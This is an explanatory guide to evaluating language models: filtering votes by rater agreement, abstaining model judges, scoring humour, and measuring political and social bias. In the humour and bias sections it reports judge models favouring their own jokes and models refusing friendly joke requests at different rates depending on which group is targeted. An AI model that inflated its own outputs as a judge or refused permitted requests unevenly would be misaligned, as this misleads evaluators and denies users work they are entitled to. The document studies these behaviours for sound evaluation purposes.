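If the votes on the contested pairs had been coin flips, X would have received about half of them, and its overall share would have been 52.4%. Dropping coin flips makes a lead look larger but doesn't change who is ahead. An evaluator can test whether the votes were coin flips by adding up those on the excluded pairs. With five raters per pair, X got 84 of 200 votes, and coin flips would produce a result at least that far from 100 only about 3% of the time. The filter is therefore discarding real preferences.

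With only 100 pairs, neither figure in the example differs significantly from 50%. A larger test would make the problem worse. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, X's 54% on the clear pairs would be a statistically significant win, but the full set would still show no detectable difference.

An evaluator who has lost the votes on the contested pairs can still calculate bounds. X won 33 of the remaining pairs. If it lost all 40 missing pairs, its share of wins would be 33%, and if it won them all, 73%. These bounds require no assumptions about the missing pairs, so they are often too wide to rank the models. Knowing the rule used to filter the pairs narrows the bounds. If the filter removed every pair on which neither joke got 80% of the votes, X must have received between 20% and 80% on each missing pair. Its overall share of the votes is then between 40.4% and 64.4%, so either model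 could still be ahead.

Excluding items with low agreement also removes the comparisons that people most want to see on a leaderboard. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long answers to research questions, compared six systems, several of similar quality. Agreement was substantially higher for three systems chosen to be clearly good, middling and bad. A filter based on agreement will therefore keep most comparisons between a strong model and a weak one, but drop many between the two best.

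### Filters also keep noise

A common filter keeps items on which five raters vote 4–1 or 5–0. An item that evenly divides the wider pool of raters still passes 37.5% of the time, because 12 of the 32 equally likely sets of five votes are 4–1 or 5–0.

The next table shows the results of applying several filters to 100 pairs of jokes. In 60 of the pairs, 90% of the public prefers one joke to the other, and in the remaining 40 the public is evenly divided.

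| Filter | Clear pairs kept | Evenly divided pairs kept | Evenly divided pairs as a share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, unanimous | 44 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 19% |
| 5 raters, 4–1 or better | 55 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 21% |
| 5 raters, unanimous | 35 of 60 | 2.5 of 40 | 7% |
| 10 raters, 8–2 or better | 56 of 60 | 4.4 of 40 | 7% |
| 20 raters, 16–4 or better | 57 of 60 | 0.5 of 40 | 1% |

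Requiring all five raters to agree removes most of the noise but discards 25 of the 60 clear pairs. Using ten raters and a looser rule removes about as much noise and discards only four clear pairs. Filtering well therefore takes many raters, and an evaluator with ten or twenty raters per item has enough votes to report the split instead.

Filtering items by evaluator agreement can be almost meaningless when the panel is small. The three evaluators for *HumorGen* all agreed on 19 of 60 pairs of jokes. If they had only two options, they would have agreed on about 15 pairs by choosing at random.

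The votes on the kept items also exaggerate how much people agree. A pair on which people are evenly divided can pass the five-rater filter only with a vote of at least 4–1, so it is recorded as a win of 80% or more for one side. To avoid this, an evaluator can use one group of raters to decide which items to keep and another to score them.

### Judges that abstain

A model judge can also filter items by giving a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, but the right threshold is hard to choose. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a sample of human ratings to set it, so that the accepted verdicts agree with people as often as the evaluator requires.

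**Estimating confidence.** The probability a judge model assigns to its own verdict overstates how likely people are to agree with it. When GPT-4 Turbo compared chatbot answers, the average gap between its confidence and its rate of agreement with people was 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to 9.5 points with a method called Simulated Annotators. It prompts the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one real person's preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities. If five simulated raters give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 that joke A is better, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.70.

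Most of the improvement comes from prompting the judge with varied examples and averaging the results, rather than from imitating different people, as the method's name suggests. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random preferences, the gap still fell to 11.3 points. Real preferences reduced it a little further.

To set the threshold, the evaluator needs a calibration set of items that people have rated, usually 500 in the paper. A program starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each one, it counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people and calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, with 90% confidence.

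Suppose the target is 90% agreement, which allows at most 10% disagreement. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge accepts 200 items and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper limit for that rate is 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, the judge accepts 280 items and disagrees on 23, or 8.2%. The upper limit is 10.7%, so the program stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

If new items come from the same source as the calibration set, the method guarantees at least a 90% chance that the program has picked a threshold at which the judge meets the target. Jung and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random divisions of each dataset. They used a cascade of three judges ending with GPT-4 Turbo, in which cheaper models passed the items they were unsure of to stronger ones.

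| Dataset | Target agreement | Items that received a verdict | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

When GPT-4 Turbo judged every item, it met neither target in any run. The guarantee also held in more than 90% of runs when the calibration set and the test set came from different chatbots, though coverage was slightly lower. This suggests that evaluators may be able to test a new model without collecting new human ratings, although the new model might differ from those chatbots more than they differed from one another.

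Using five simulated raters made the cascade cost almost three times as much as judging each Arena item once with GPT-4 Turbo. With one rater, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 Turbo and still covered 60.9% of the items, so one is probably enough for most purposes.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) estimates the judge's confidence by showing it each pair in both orders and averaging the results. If the judge gives joke A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, so the judge will probably abstain. It would have seemed very sure if it had seen only the first order. To set the threshold for a 10% error limit, each correct verdict accepted on the calibration set earns 0.1 points and each wrong one loses 0.9, and the program picks the loosest threshold that leaves at least one point. If 300 verdicts are accepted, up to 29 can be wrong.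 This guarantee is weaker than that of Jung and colleagues, because it limits the error rate on average over many calibration sets, while their method meets the target for at least nine sets in ten.

At the 10% limit, coverage ranged from 24.6% for a small model on MT-Bench to 98.3% for a larger one on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons from many sources. On Chatbot Arena, the best of the four judges reached 58.3%. Badshah and colleagues removed all ties before the test, so if 35% of Arena votes are ties, that judge covered only about 38% of all votes.

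#### Estimating risk without human ratings

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates how far to trust a panel's verdict on a single item without human ratings. In two of its five tests, five open models judged every pair of answers under six conditions, giving 30 verdicts per pair. The conditions combined both orders of the answers with three rubrics: a standard one, a strict one that rejected any answer with a material error, and one with an instruction to check the facts first.

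A statistical model then calculates three warning signs for each item. The panel's overall preference may be close to even, individual judges may be uncertain or depart from what the other judges' verdicts predict, and verdicts may change with the order or the rubric. Each sign becomes a percentile, *z*, relative to other items, and the risk score is

1 − [(1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂)(1 − *z*₃)]^(1/3).

One item scored 0.79, the average of its percentile ranks (84th, 78th and 75th). The judges had split 3–2 in favor of the answer that people rejected.

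| Test | Panel's error rate, all items | Error rate, lowest-risk half |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (17 judges, two orders) | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| LLMBar (five judges, six conditions) | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (five judges, six conditions) | 21.0% | 16.0% |

"Error" means that the panel's majority differed from the human label. The score is useful for deciding which items to show people first, but about one in five verdicts was still wrong in the safest half of the Arena items. A simpler measure based only on the judges' votes lowered the Arena error rate to 22.2%, so most of the gain doesn't require the full method. The LLMEval² result is weak evidence because each test had only 40 items.

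Changing the conditions is most useful when the judges agree. On one Arena pair, every judge picked the answer that the human voter had rejected, so a vote count would have revealed no problem. But swapping the order of the answers moved the judges' probabilities more than on almost any other pair, which gave the item a risk score of 0.97. Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when judges share a bias. The tests with six conditions also provide little evidence about taste. In one example from the paper, the task is to write an eight-character password and one answer has ten characters, so counting is enough to find the better one.

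### What a guarantee means when people disagree

The meaning of a promised 90% agreement with people depends on the human labels in the calibration set. It does not necessarily mean that nine people in ten will accept each verdict.

When several people rated each item, as with the Reddit summaries, Jung and colleagues count a verdict as correct if it matches the majority. A verdict for joke A therefore counts as correct whether 95% or 55% of people prefer A. If a judge meets a guarantee of matching the majority on 90% of items, and the average majority is 70%, it still agrees with a random person only about 66% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which covers judges of code summaries and similar texts, found that combined labels of this kind often make judges appear to match or surpass people when raters disagree.

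Chatbot Arena has only one vote per item, so the guarantee there covers agreement with a single voter instead of a majority. If voters split 60–40 on an item, no judge can match a random voter more than 60% of the time. To reach 85% agreement, even a perfect judge has to accept mainly items with large majorities and abstain on the rest. The guarantee therefore doesn't help an evaluator score a joke that divides its audience, because majority labels hide the disagreement and single votes lead the judge to abstain on most such items.

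A judge's abstention is a reason to ask people about an item, but it isn't evidence that they would disagree. Jung and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each of a sample of Arena items. On average, 90.2% of raters sided with the majority on items the judge had evaluated, and 81.5% did on items where it had abstained. The difference is real, but 81.5% is still fairly high, since coin flips would give 75% with three raters and 69% with five. Many of the items where the judge abstained must have had a clear favourite that it couldn't identify.

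The guarantee also applies only to the average over all accepted items. If a judge accepts 80 puns and 20 political jokes, and agrees with people on 95% of the puns but only 70% of the political jokes, its overall agreement is 90%, which meets the 90% target. An evaluator who plans to report topics separately needs a calibration set for each topic.

### When the tested model refuses

Sometimes a response can't be scored for quality because the model declined to write the joke or answer the question. The refusal is itself a result, and raters could agree perfectly that it happened, but collecting more ratings won't produce a quality score.

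Dropping refusals from the score can reward a model for avoiding difficult prompts. Suppose model P answers all 100 requests for jokes, and 60 of its jokes are funny. Model Q refuses the 40 riskiest requests, and 39 of its 60 jokes are funny. Q's success rate is 65%, compared with 60% for P. But if 42 of P's jokes on the 60 requests that Q accepted are funny, P's rate on those requests is 70%, and its overall rate is lower than Q's only because it also attempted the harder requests.

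Scoring refusals as neutral can make a model that leans to one side look balanced. For example, on a scale of political leaning from −2 (left) to +2 (right), a model might refuse 93 of 100 questions and average −1.5 on the other seven. If refusals count as 0, its overall average is about −0.1, and it seems almost neutral.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, avoid both problems by modelling refusal and leaning in two stages. They asked six models how far they agreed with 105 statements about US social and economic policy, 105 times each. The models answered in their own words, and another model sorted the answers into four levels, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or marked them "prefer not to answer".

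The first stage uses only whether the model answered. It comes from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a person's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In its standard form, the probability that a model with a tendency to refuse of θ declines statement *i* is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(θ − βᵢ))).

βᵢ is the tendency at which a model declines the statement half the time, and αᵢ measures how sharply the statement separates models that refuse from models that don't. If β is 0 and α is 2, a model with θ = 1 declines 88% of the time and one with θ = −1 declines 12%.

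The second stage uses only the answers that take a position, and estimates a separate score for how far left or right the model leans. The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be larger for some statements than for others. Each model gets two scores, so refusing to answer can't move its left-right score towards the centre.

ChatGPT 3.5 declined to take a position 92.55% of the time, and a small Llama model 55.02% of the time. Versions trained to be liberal or conservative declined at most 12.56% of the time. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated how ideological ordinary models are, because many of those studies forced the models to pick a level of agreement.

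That conclusion seems too strong for ChatGPT 3.5. The evidence for its leaning comes from the roughly 7% of answers in which it took a side, and it may have done so where taking a side was least controversial. The sorting also seems to have put a careful account of both views in the same category as a flat refusal, although a user would value them very differently. Wachter and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study whose scores depend on the models trained to lean left and right, and the models are now old. The two-stage design is still good for current models.

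A middle option such as "maybe" doesn't solve the problem. Wachter and colleagues cite survey research in which middle options made people's answers more ambiguous, and they argue that such an option differs from an option to decline to answer. A rubric for model outputs should likewise have separate codes for "took a balanced position" and "did not answer".

Refusals can also be a form of bias. If a model refuses 40 of 50 requests for jokes about one party and 10 of 50 about the other, it has treated the parties differently, even if the jokes it does write are equally funny and equally harsh. This is why Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which a later section covers, measures refusals separately.

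### Reporting what was left out

An evaluator should choose the filter before seeing how the models score. Otherwise, in the comparison of X and Y, someone who preferred X could set the filter at 80% agreement, someone who preferred Y could use no filter, and both could defend their choice. Writing down the rule, the number of raters and how to handle ties and refusals in advance prevents either from picking the filter that favors their model. If the rule turns out to be bad, the evaluator can change it and report both versions.

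Reports should give coverage separately for each model and topic, because a single overall figure can hide a change in what the test measures. If a test is half puns and half political satire, and a filter keeps 85% of the puns but only 40% of the satire, puns make up 68% of the remaining items. If model X wins 60% of the time on puns and 45% on satire, its overall win rate rises from 52.5% to 55.2% just because the mixture changed. Giving each topic its original weight brings the figure back to 52.5%, provided the satire the filter kept resembles the satire it removed.

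*HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test cases for software that detects hate speech, shows how to exclude items without unbalancing a test set. Five trained raters checked each of 3,901 cases against a label the researchers had assigned. For 22 cases, fewer than four raters agreed with the label. The researchers had generated the cases by inserting different groups into the same sentence templates, so removing only those 22 would have left some groups with fewer cases than others. They instead removed every case built from the same templates, 173 in all, and kept 3,728. They lost few cases because raters agreed on almost everything, but a similar rule for jokes might exclude every item.

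Finally, a report should give the results with and without the excluded items, along with the bounds if those items have no scores. For X and Y, a fair report would be: "X received 49.2% of the votes on all 100 pairs. On the 60 pairs where at least 80% of raters preferred the same joke, it received 54%. We set the 80% rule before collecting votes. The rule removed 12 of the 50 pairs of puns and 28 of the 50 pairs of political jokes. Neither model refused any request."

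## Scoring humour

"Humour evaluation" can mean testing whether a model can explain a joke, predict which of two jokes people will prefer, or write a funny one. These are different skills, and a model that explains a joke perfectly may still be unable to predict whether anyone will laugh at it.

### Explaining, predicting and writing jokes

Explanations of jokes can be scored against an answer key. One joke from Reddit is that new Teslas come not with a new car smell but with an "Elon Musk". A complete explanation has to mention that Musk runs Tesla and that musk is a scent, whether or not the reader likes the joke.

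In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) collected 600 jokes and wrote a reference explanation for each. Half were puns, either on a word with two meanings or on words that sound alike. The other half came from Reddit, and half of those were about people or events in the news. Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 explained every joke. One of the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy (how free it was of errors) and for completeness (how little it left out).

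The models did best on puns with double meanings and worst on topical jokes. One topical joke alluded to a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods, but GPT-4o Mini explained it as a joke about teenagers being messy eaters. A news article is enough to prove that explanation wrong. Two outside raters scored 320 of the explanations and agreed with the researcher on whether an explanation was good about 80% of the time. Even with an answer key, raters can disagree about how much an omission matters.

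Predictions of which joke people will prefer can only be scored against the recorded preferences of a particular audience, which may not match another audience's. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained small statistical models to predict which of two jokes people preferred, using votes from Reddit, paid raters and visitors to a website called Humor Arena. The model trained on Reddit votes was right 83% of the time on other Reddit jokes, but only 52% and 51% on the other two sets, where guessing would score 50%. Differences in taste may explain the drop, but the jokes also differed between sets, and Reddit votes depend partly on how many people happened to see a joke. The model trained on Humor Arena votes transferred better, scoring 61% on each of the other sets.

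A newly written joke doesn't have even that kind of answer key, because nobody has voted on it yet. The evaluator has to ask an audience to rate it or predict how an audience would react.

### What people think of models' jokes

The largest collections of votes on jokes come from *The New Yorker*, which prints a cartoon without a caption each week and invites readers to supply one. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2023) used this contest to test whether models could match captions to cartoons, pick out winning captions and explain them. The best model was about 30 percentage points less accurate than people at matching, and people preferred human-written explanations to GPT-4's more than two-thirds of the time. *Humor in AI* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gathered over 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions and found that the GPT-4 and Claude models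 of the time wrote weaker captions than the best contestants. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the ratings are still useful for testing predictions.

In a study by Gorenz and Schwarz, lay raters scored an early ChatGPT's headlines about as highly as *The Onion*'s, and its jokes above those of most ordinary people who attempted the same short writing tasks. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski et al., 2024) reports less favourable views from 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. After writing material with language models in three-hour workshops, most found the models poor writing partners, and one compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s".

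Both groups can be right, because they answered different questions. The lay raters read a finished joke and reported how much it amused them. The comedians wanted material for their own acts that suited their style and would work on stage. Comedians have also heard far more jokes, so they recognise a stock premise that might still surprise a student.

Newer models have had mixed results. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, people rated replies to 200 *Oogiri* prompts from 0 to 4, with four raters per reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies averaged 1.80. Human replies that received a middling number of votes on the original websites averaged 1.91, and the most popular ones averaged 2.56. The comparison with the most popular replies favours the humans, because each model had one attempt, while the top human reply was the best of at least ten, and sometimes of more than a hundred.

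Selection can also favour the machine. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes MWAHAHA, a competition in which computer systems wrote jokes from prompts such as news headlines and people voted on pairs of jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system came first in English. It generated 50 candidates for each prompt and used a model of audience preferences to pick one, so its win reflects good selection as well as good writing.

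Two smaller studies appear in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor* (2026). Lemmens and colleagues found no significant difference between people's ratings of insults from televised celebrity roasts and their ratings of GPT-4o's imitations, and people had trouble telling the two apart. Agrawal and Mamidi compared jokes by five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on 50 themes. Raters showed no significant preference for any size overall, but they preferred the largest model on the themes where they agreed with each other (*p* = 0.039). This is weak evidence of a general advantage, because it excludes the jokes people disagreed about.

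### How model judges score jokes

Agrawal and Mamidi also used a model judge, which ranked the five Qwen3 models in exact order of size. The judge's choices depended much more on position and length than people's did, so the ranking may partly reflect those factors rather than how funny the models were.

The *Oogiri* study tested judges more directly by having three models rate the same replies that people had rated, with the same instructions. The replies included deliberately serious answers and popular jokes that people had written for a different prompt, both of which should have scored badly. The table shows the average funniness ratings.

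| Reply | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular human reply | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Least popular human reply | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4.1's joke | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Joke from a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

All three judges distinguished jokes from serious answers, but they barely distinguished good jokes from bad ones. People rated the most popular replies 1.33 points above the least popular, while GPT-4.1 rated them only 0.18 points higher. The judges also gave high scores to jokes that had nothing to do with the prompt. GPT-4.1 gave these jokes lower scores for relevance but hardly reduced their scores for funniness.

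Across all the replies, the judges' funniness scores had rank correlations of only 0.17 to 0.27 with people's. Some of this weakness is noise, because the average of four raters isn't very reliable for a single reply. But noise can't explain the results for mismatched jokes, which are averages over 200 prompts. The judges date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. An evaluator can easily repeat the test on them by attaching jokes to the wrong prompts and checking whether the scores fall.

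Tikhonov and Ivanov got even worse results from a simple judge. When they asked a model only which of two jokes was better, it matched people's choices 32% to 41% of the time, depending on the set of jokes, while guessing would have scored 50%. Either the judge tended to prefer the jokes that people liked less, or the researchers counted unclear answers as wrong, and they don't say which.

They got much better results by fitting the judge to the audience. A language model first listed differences between pairs of jokes, which the researchers condensed into 17 features such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. A language model then compared each pair on every feature, and a statistical model learned from human votes how much each feature mattered. This raised accuracy to between 64% and 83%. A language model may therefore be useful for describing jokes even if it is bad at predicting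 what people find funny.

#### Scores, pairs and self-preference

In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) tried several ways of getting a judge to distinguish better jokes from worse ones. Llama 3.3 70B rated about 12,000 jokes on four criteria, and a formula combined each joke's ratings into a score out of 100, but 88.5% of the jokes got exactly 70. On a single scale from 1 to 20, 82.7% of the scores fell between 13 and 16. They therefore had judges compare pairs of jokes instead, and used the Bradley–Terry model to rank nine language models from the results.

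GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were rejected as judges because each had picked its own jokes in 87.5% of its matches in a small trial. This is good evidence that Gemini favours its own jokes, which won only 62.6% of their matches on similar headlines when Llama was the judge. It is poor evidence that GPT-5 does the same, because its jokes also won 84.0% of the time under Llama.

The final judges, Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B, disagreed about the order of only two of the 36 pairs of models, but this may be because they share the same preferences. In *Cards Against LLMs*, models agreed with one another more than with people, partly because they favoured cards in certain positions. Ajayi and Mitra needed human votes to find out whether the ranking reflects what people find funny.

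#### Do the judges agree with people?

Three people compared 90 pairs of jokes for *HumorRank* and could call a tie. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42 among the three people and 0.43 with Llama's votes added. Both figures look respectable for humour, but they depend on the researchers' choice to label each vote with the name of the winning model rather than "first joke" or "second joke".

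Suppose two raters flip a coin for every pair, and all nine models win equally often. The raters agree on half of the pairs. But two votes drawn at random from the whole set name the same model only one time in nine, so the formula puts chance agreement at 0.11. Alpha is then

(0.50 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.44.

If the votes were recorded as "first" or "second", chance agreement would be 0.50 and coin flips would give an alpha of 0, as they should. As the votes were actually recorded, the three people's alpha of 0.42 is about what random answers would produce, unless they often chose a tie, which would lower the figure for coin flips.

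Ajayi and Mitra also tested whether two of the three people agreed with Llama less often than with each other. They found no significant difference (*p* = 0.808) and treat this as practical evidence that the judge is reliable. But a high *p*-value doesn't show that the two rates are equal. With 90 pairs and agreement near 50%, the margin of error on their difference is about 15 percentage points. Showing that the judge is within five points of a person would take roughly 1,700 pairs. The comparison also means little if people agree only by chance, because random choices would match theirs just as often.

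*HumorGen*, by the same two researchers, has a similar problem. Its judge, Llama again, matched the majority of three people on 35 of 60 pairs (58.3%), with a 95% interval of about 46% to 71%. A tie option would make a match by chance less likely, but raters were instructed to vote for the funnier joke, with no mention of ties, so coin flips would match the majority half the time. Coin flips would match on at least 35 pairs about one time in eight, so the paper isn't justified in describing the result as "well above chance".

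The judge also matched 52.4% of people's individual votes. If there were no ties, the two figures imply that it matched people on only about nine of the 19 pairs where all three agreed, which should have been the easiest. With so few pairs, the low score may be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that the judge can identify clear favourites.

The raters weren't a typical audience either. Ajayi and Mitra chose three master's students in computer science or AI from 12 candidates, partly because the three agreed with one another in a trial. Even so, all three agreed only slightly more often than three coin flips would.

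These weaknesses matter because *HumorGen* uses Llama both to pick the jokes for training its small models and to rank the finished models. Llama ranked one of the small models third out of 15, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model trained on jokes that one judge picked will do well with that judge. The Qwen judge gave a similar ranking, but it may favour the same kinds of jokes. The human votes can't settle the question, because the researchers split the 60 pairs among 12 comparisons, leaving only five pairs for each.

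Both studies deliberately used pairs in which both jokes were decent, and people would probably agree more about a pair in which one joke obviously failed. So the judges may still be right that GPT-5 writes better jokes than a small model that loses over 90% of its matches, but the evidence doesn't support using them to choose between two good models.

### What ratings of single jokes miss

Rating jokes one at a time doesn't show how often a model repeats them. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that over 90% of them repeated the same 25. If people gave each of those 25 jokes a 5 out of 6, ChatGPT would average about 5 even though it rarely told any others. Newer models may repeat themselves less, though researchers still disagree about how similar models' open-ended outputs are.

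The simplest way to measure repetition is to collect a few hundred jokes, group those that share a premise or punchline, and count the groups. Software can find near-copies by comparing the jokes' meanings, but a person should check the groups, because two jokes can use different words for the same idea.

The prompt affects how often a model falls back on old jokes. A model can answer "Tell me a joke" with a stock joke, but it has to adapt an old joke at least somewhat to fit a headline from this morning. MWAHAHA, a competition in the SemEval series, used headlines and pairs of rare words for this reason. Entrants received prompts but no rated jokes to learn from.

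Raters may also give a model credit for a joke it copied. In another paper from the humour workshop, Amir and colleagues tested whether software could measure originality. Three professional comedians rated 400 jokes by GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, along with 80 from another source. The software measured how far each joke was from a collection of a million Reddit jokes, and that distance correlated at 0.37 with the comedians' originality ratings.

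Combining three measures raised the correlation to 0.40. The researchers calculate that this captures 82% of the variance that any measure could have predicted, given how widely even professional comedians disagreed on what counts as original. The highest possible correlation was therefore only about 0.44. Such software can pick out suspicious jokes for a person to look up, but it shouldn't be used to decide which ones are copies.

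Ratings of written jokes also leave out delivery. Zribi and colleagues, in the same proceedings, analysed 90 filmed stand-up specials and found that audiences laughed less during topics where the comedians moved around more (a correlation of −0.75 across 24 topics). This could be because comedians stand still before a punchline, although the topics themselves may explain some of the correlation.

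*HumorGen* shows how a text-only test can penalise jokes written for the stage. One model's rating from the judge fell from 1,084 to 653 after further training on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian. The researchers attribute the fall to stand-up's reliance on live delivery. That may be right, but a rating based only on text can't show whether the new jokes would have worked on stage.

### A protocol for comparing two models' jokes

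Suppose a satirical website wants to know whether model X or model Y writes headlines that its readers find funnier.

1. Collect 200 topics from the past two weeks of news, so that neither model can rely on a joke it has already seen. Give both models the same instructions and keep the first headline each one writes. If the website would normally choose the best of ten, do that for both models, with the same editor choosing and the models' names hidden.
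2. Group each model's headlines by premise, and search the web for close matches. Leave repeated premises in the test, because readers would see them too. Remove copied jokes only under a rule written in advance, and report the results with and without them.
3. Recruit 100 regular readers and show each of them 20 pairs of headlines on the same topic, with the authors hidden and the order random. This gives 2,000 votes, or ten per topic. Ask "Which headline do you find funnier?" and offer five answers: the first, the second, equally funny, neither is funny, and "I don't get at least one of them".
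4. Ask separately whether either headline offended the reader. Whether a model mocks some groups more readily than others is a question of bias, and it needs different prompts.
5. Show another 200 readers ten headlines in a row from a single model, with 100 readers for each model, and ask how much they would like to read more, from 0 to 6. Reusing a premise costs a model little when readers compare single headlines, but it may become tiresome over ten.

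MWAHAHA collected its votes in a similar way, from volunteers and paid raters who could skip any pair. It gave systems the same rank when the votes showed no clear difference between them. This is less misleading than a strict order based on tiny differences, though it can look odd, because A may tie with B, and B with C, even when A is clearly better than C.

The website's readers might vote as follows.

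| Answer | Votes |
|---|---|
| X is funnier | 840 |
| Y is funnier | 660 |
| Equally funny | 180 |
| Neither is funny | 280 |
| "I don't get at least one of them" | 40 |

X won 56% of the 1,500 votes that picked a winner. If these votes were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. But the votes on one topic all concern the same two headlines, so they provide less information than votes on different topics would. If readers' preference for X varies between topics with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin grows to about 3.6 points, giving an interval of 52% to 60%.

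The evaluator can estimate that standard deviation from the data. A program can repeatedly draw topics and readers at random, with replacement, and recalculate X's share each time. The spread of the results gives the margin, including any effect of readers who consistently prefer one model's style.

Readers who understood both headlines found neither funny in 14% of their votes. If that share were 60%, the website might use neither model, even if X were still ahead.

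A model judge can rate the same 200 pairs in both orders, which takes little extra work once the human votes exist. It should also rate 50 headlines attached to the wrong topics. If the scores for those don't drop sharply, or if its choices agree only weakly with the readers' votes, the website shouldn't use it. Otherwise, the website can use it to discard weak headlines and to supplement a smaller human sample when either model changes.

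The website could then report: "Regular readers preferred X's headlines to Y's in 56% of the votes that picked a winner (95% interval 52% to 60%). We used the first headline each model wrote on each of 200 recent news topics. Readers found neither headline funny in 14% of votes. X reused a premise in 31 of its headlines and Y in 12. Readers who saw ten headlines in a row wanted more from X and Y about equally (3.4 and 3.5, with a margin of error of 0.4 on the difference)."

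## Scoring political and social bias

Raters asked "Is this answer biased?" must each choose what to compare the answer with. One may want it to follow the evidence even when that favors one party, while another wants equal space for both parties. Evaluators therefore ask narrower questions instead. Each question rests on an assumption about what fairness is, and a model can do well under one assumption and badly under another.

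### Stereotypes and swapped identities

Evaluators can create a correct answer for some questions about social bias by leaving out the fact needed to choose between the people described. Parrish and colleagues did this in 2022 for BBQ, a large set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. An item in the same style might describe a teenager and a pensioner waiting at a bank's help desk, and ask which of them had forgotten a password. The options are the teenager, the pensioner and "can't be determined". Nothing in the description shows who forgot, so "can't be determined" is correct, and a model that names the pensioner is guessing.

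The direction of the wrong guesses matters too. Suppose a model is asked 200 of these questions. It correctly declines to choose on 160, follows the stereotype on 30 and goes against it on 10. Its accuracy is 80%, and its bias score is (30 − 10)/200, or 0.10. A model that guessed at random on the same 40 questions would have the same accuracy, but its bias score would be near zero because its errors would roughly cancel out.

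A model could get a perfect score by always answering "can't be determined", so BBQ also has versions of its items that supply the missing fact. If the description adds that the teenager couldn't remember the password, that answer is wrong. These versions also test whether a model is more accurate when the facts fit the stereotype than when they contradict it.

BBQ needs no human raters, so it is cheap to run and easy to repeat. But a model that never guesses when a BBQ question gives too little information might still write crueller jokes about pensioners than about teenagers.

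To test whether a model treats groups differently, an evaluator can swap the identities in a request and compare the responses. Raters then only have to decide what the model did with each request, not whether a joke is biased. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 for jokes told by a member of one group about a member of another, then reversed the roles. They combined 80 request templates, half friendly and half openly malicious, with 121 pairings of speaker and target.

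The main measure is the gap between a model's refusal rates for a joke request and for the same request with the speaker and target swapped. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused requests for a wealthy person's joke about poor people more often than the reverse, by 67.5 percentage points. For Grok 4, the gap was 3.8 points. On average, the four models other than Grok refused 71% of requests for an American's joke about a Chinese person and 41% of requests for the reverse.

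GPT-4o labeled each response as a refusal or not, and a human annotator agreed with the label on 96.9% of 1,540 responses. Agreement this high is possible because whether the user got the kind of joke they asked for is a nearly factual question.

A model can have a gap of zero by refusing every request or by writing every joke, however vicious, so a zero gap isn't necessarily good. Kim and colleagues want models to refuse malicious requests and accept friendly ones in both directions. Since half the templates are malicious, this ideal model would refuse 50% of requests each way, the same rate expected from a model that refuses at random half the time. Evaluators can tell the two apart by reporting refusal rates separately for friendly and malicious requests.

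In a second experiment, the models judged a speaker's motive for telling a fixed joke. Even when the joke mentioned no group, they called the motive malicious 46.2% of the time when an able-bodied person told it to a physically disabled person, and 21.4% of the time when the roles were reversed. The models rarely chose "uncertain", the equivalent of BBQ's "can't be determined". The researchers varied the word for "uncertain", as BBQ does, in case the models were avoiding a particular word.

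It is debatable whether swapping identities should change such judgements. Many people think it is worse for the powerful to mock the weak than the reverse, and Kim and colleagues also reject identical treatment as the goal. They want a model's answers to reflect the whole situation, and to express uncertainty when the model has little information beyond who belongs to which group. An evaluator who swaps identities therefore has to decide in advance which differences are acceptable.

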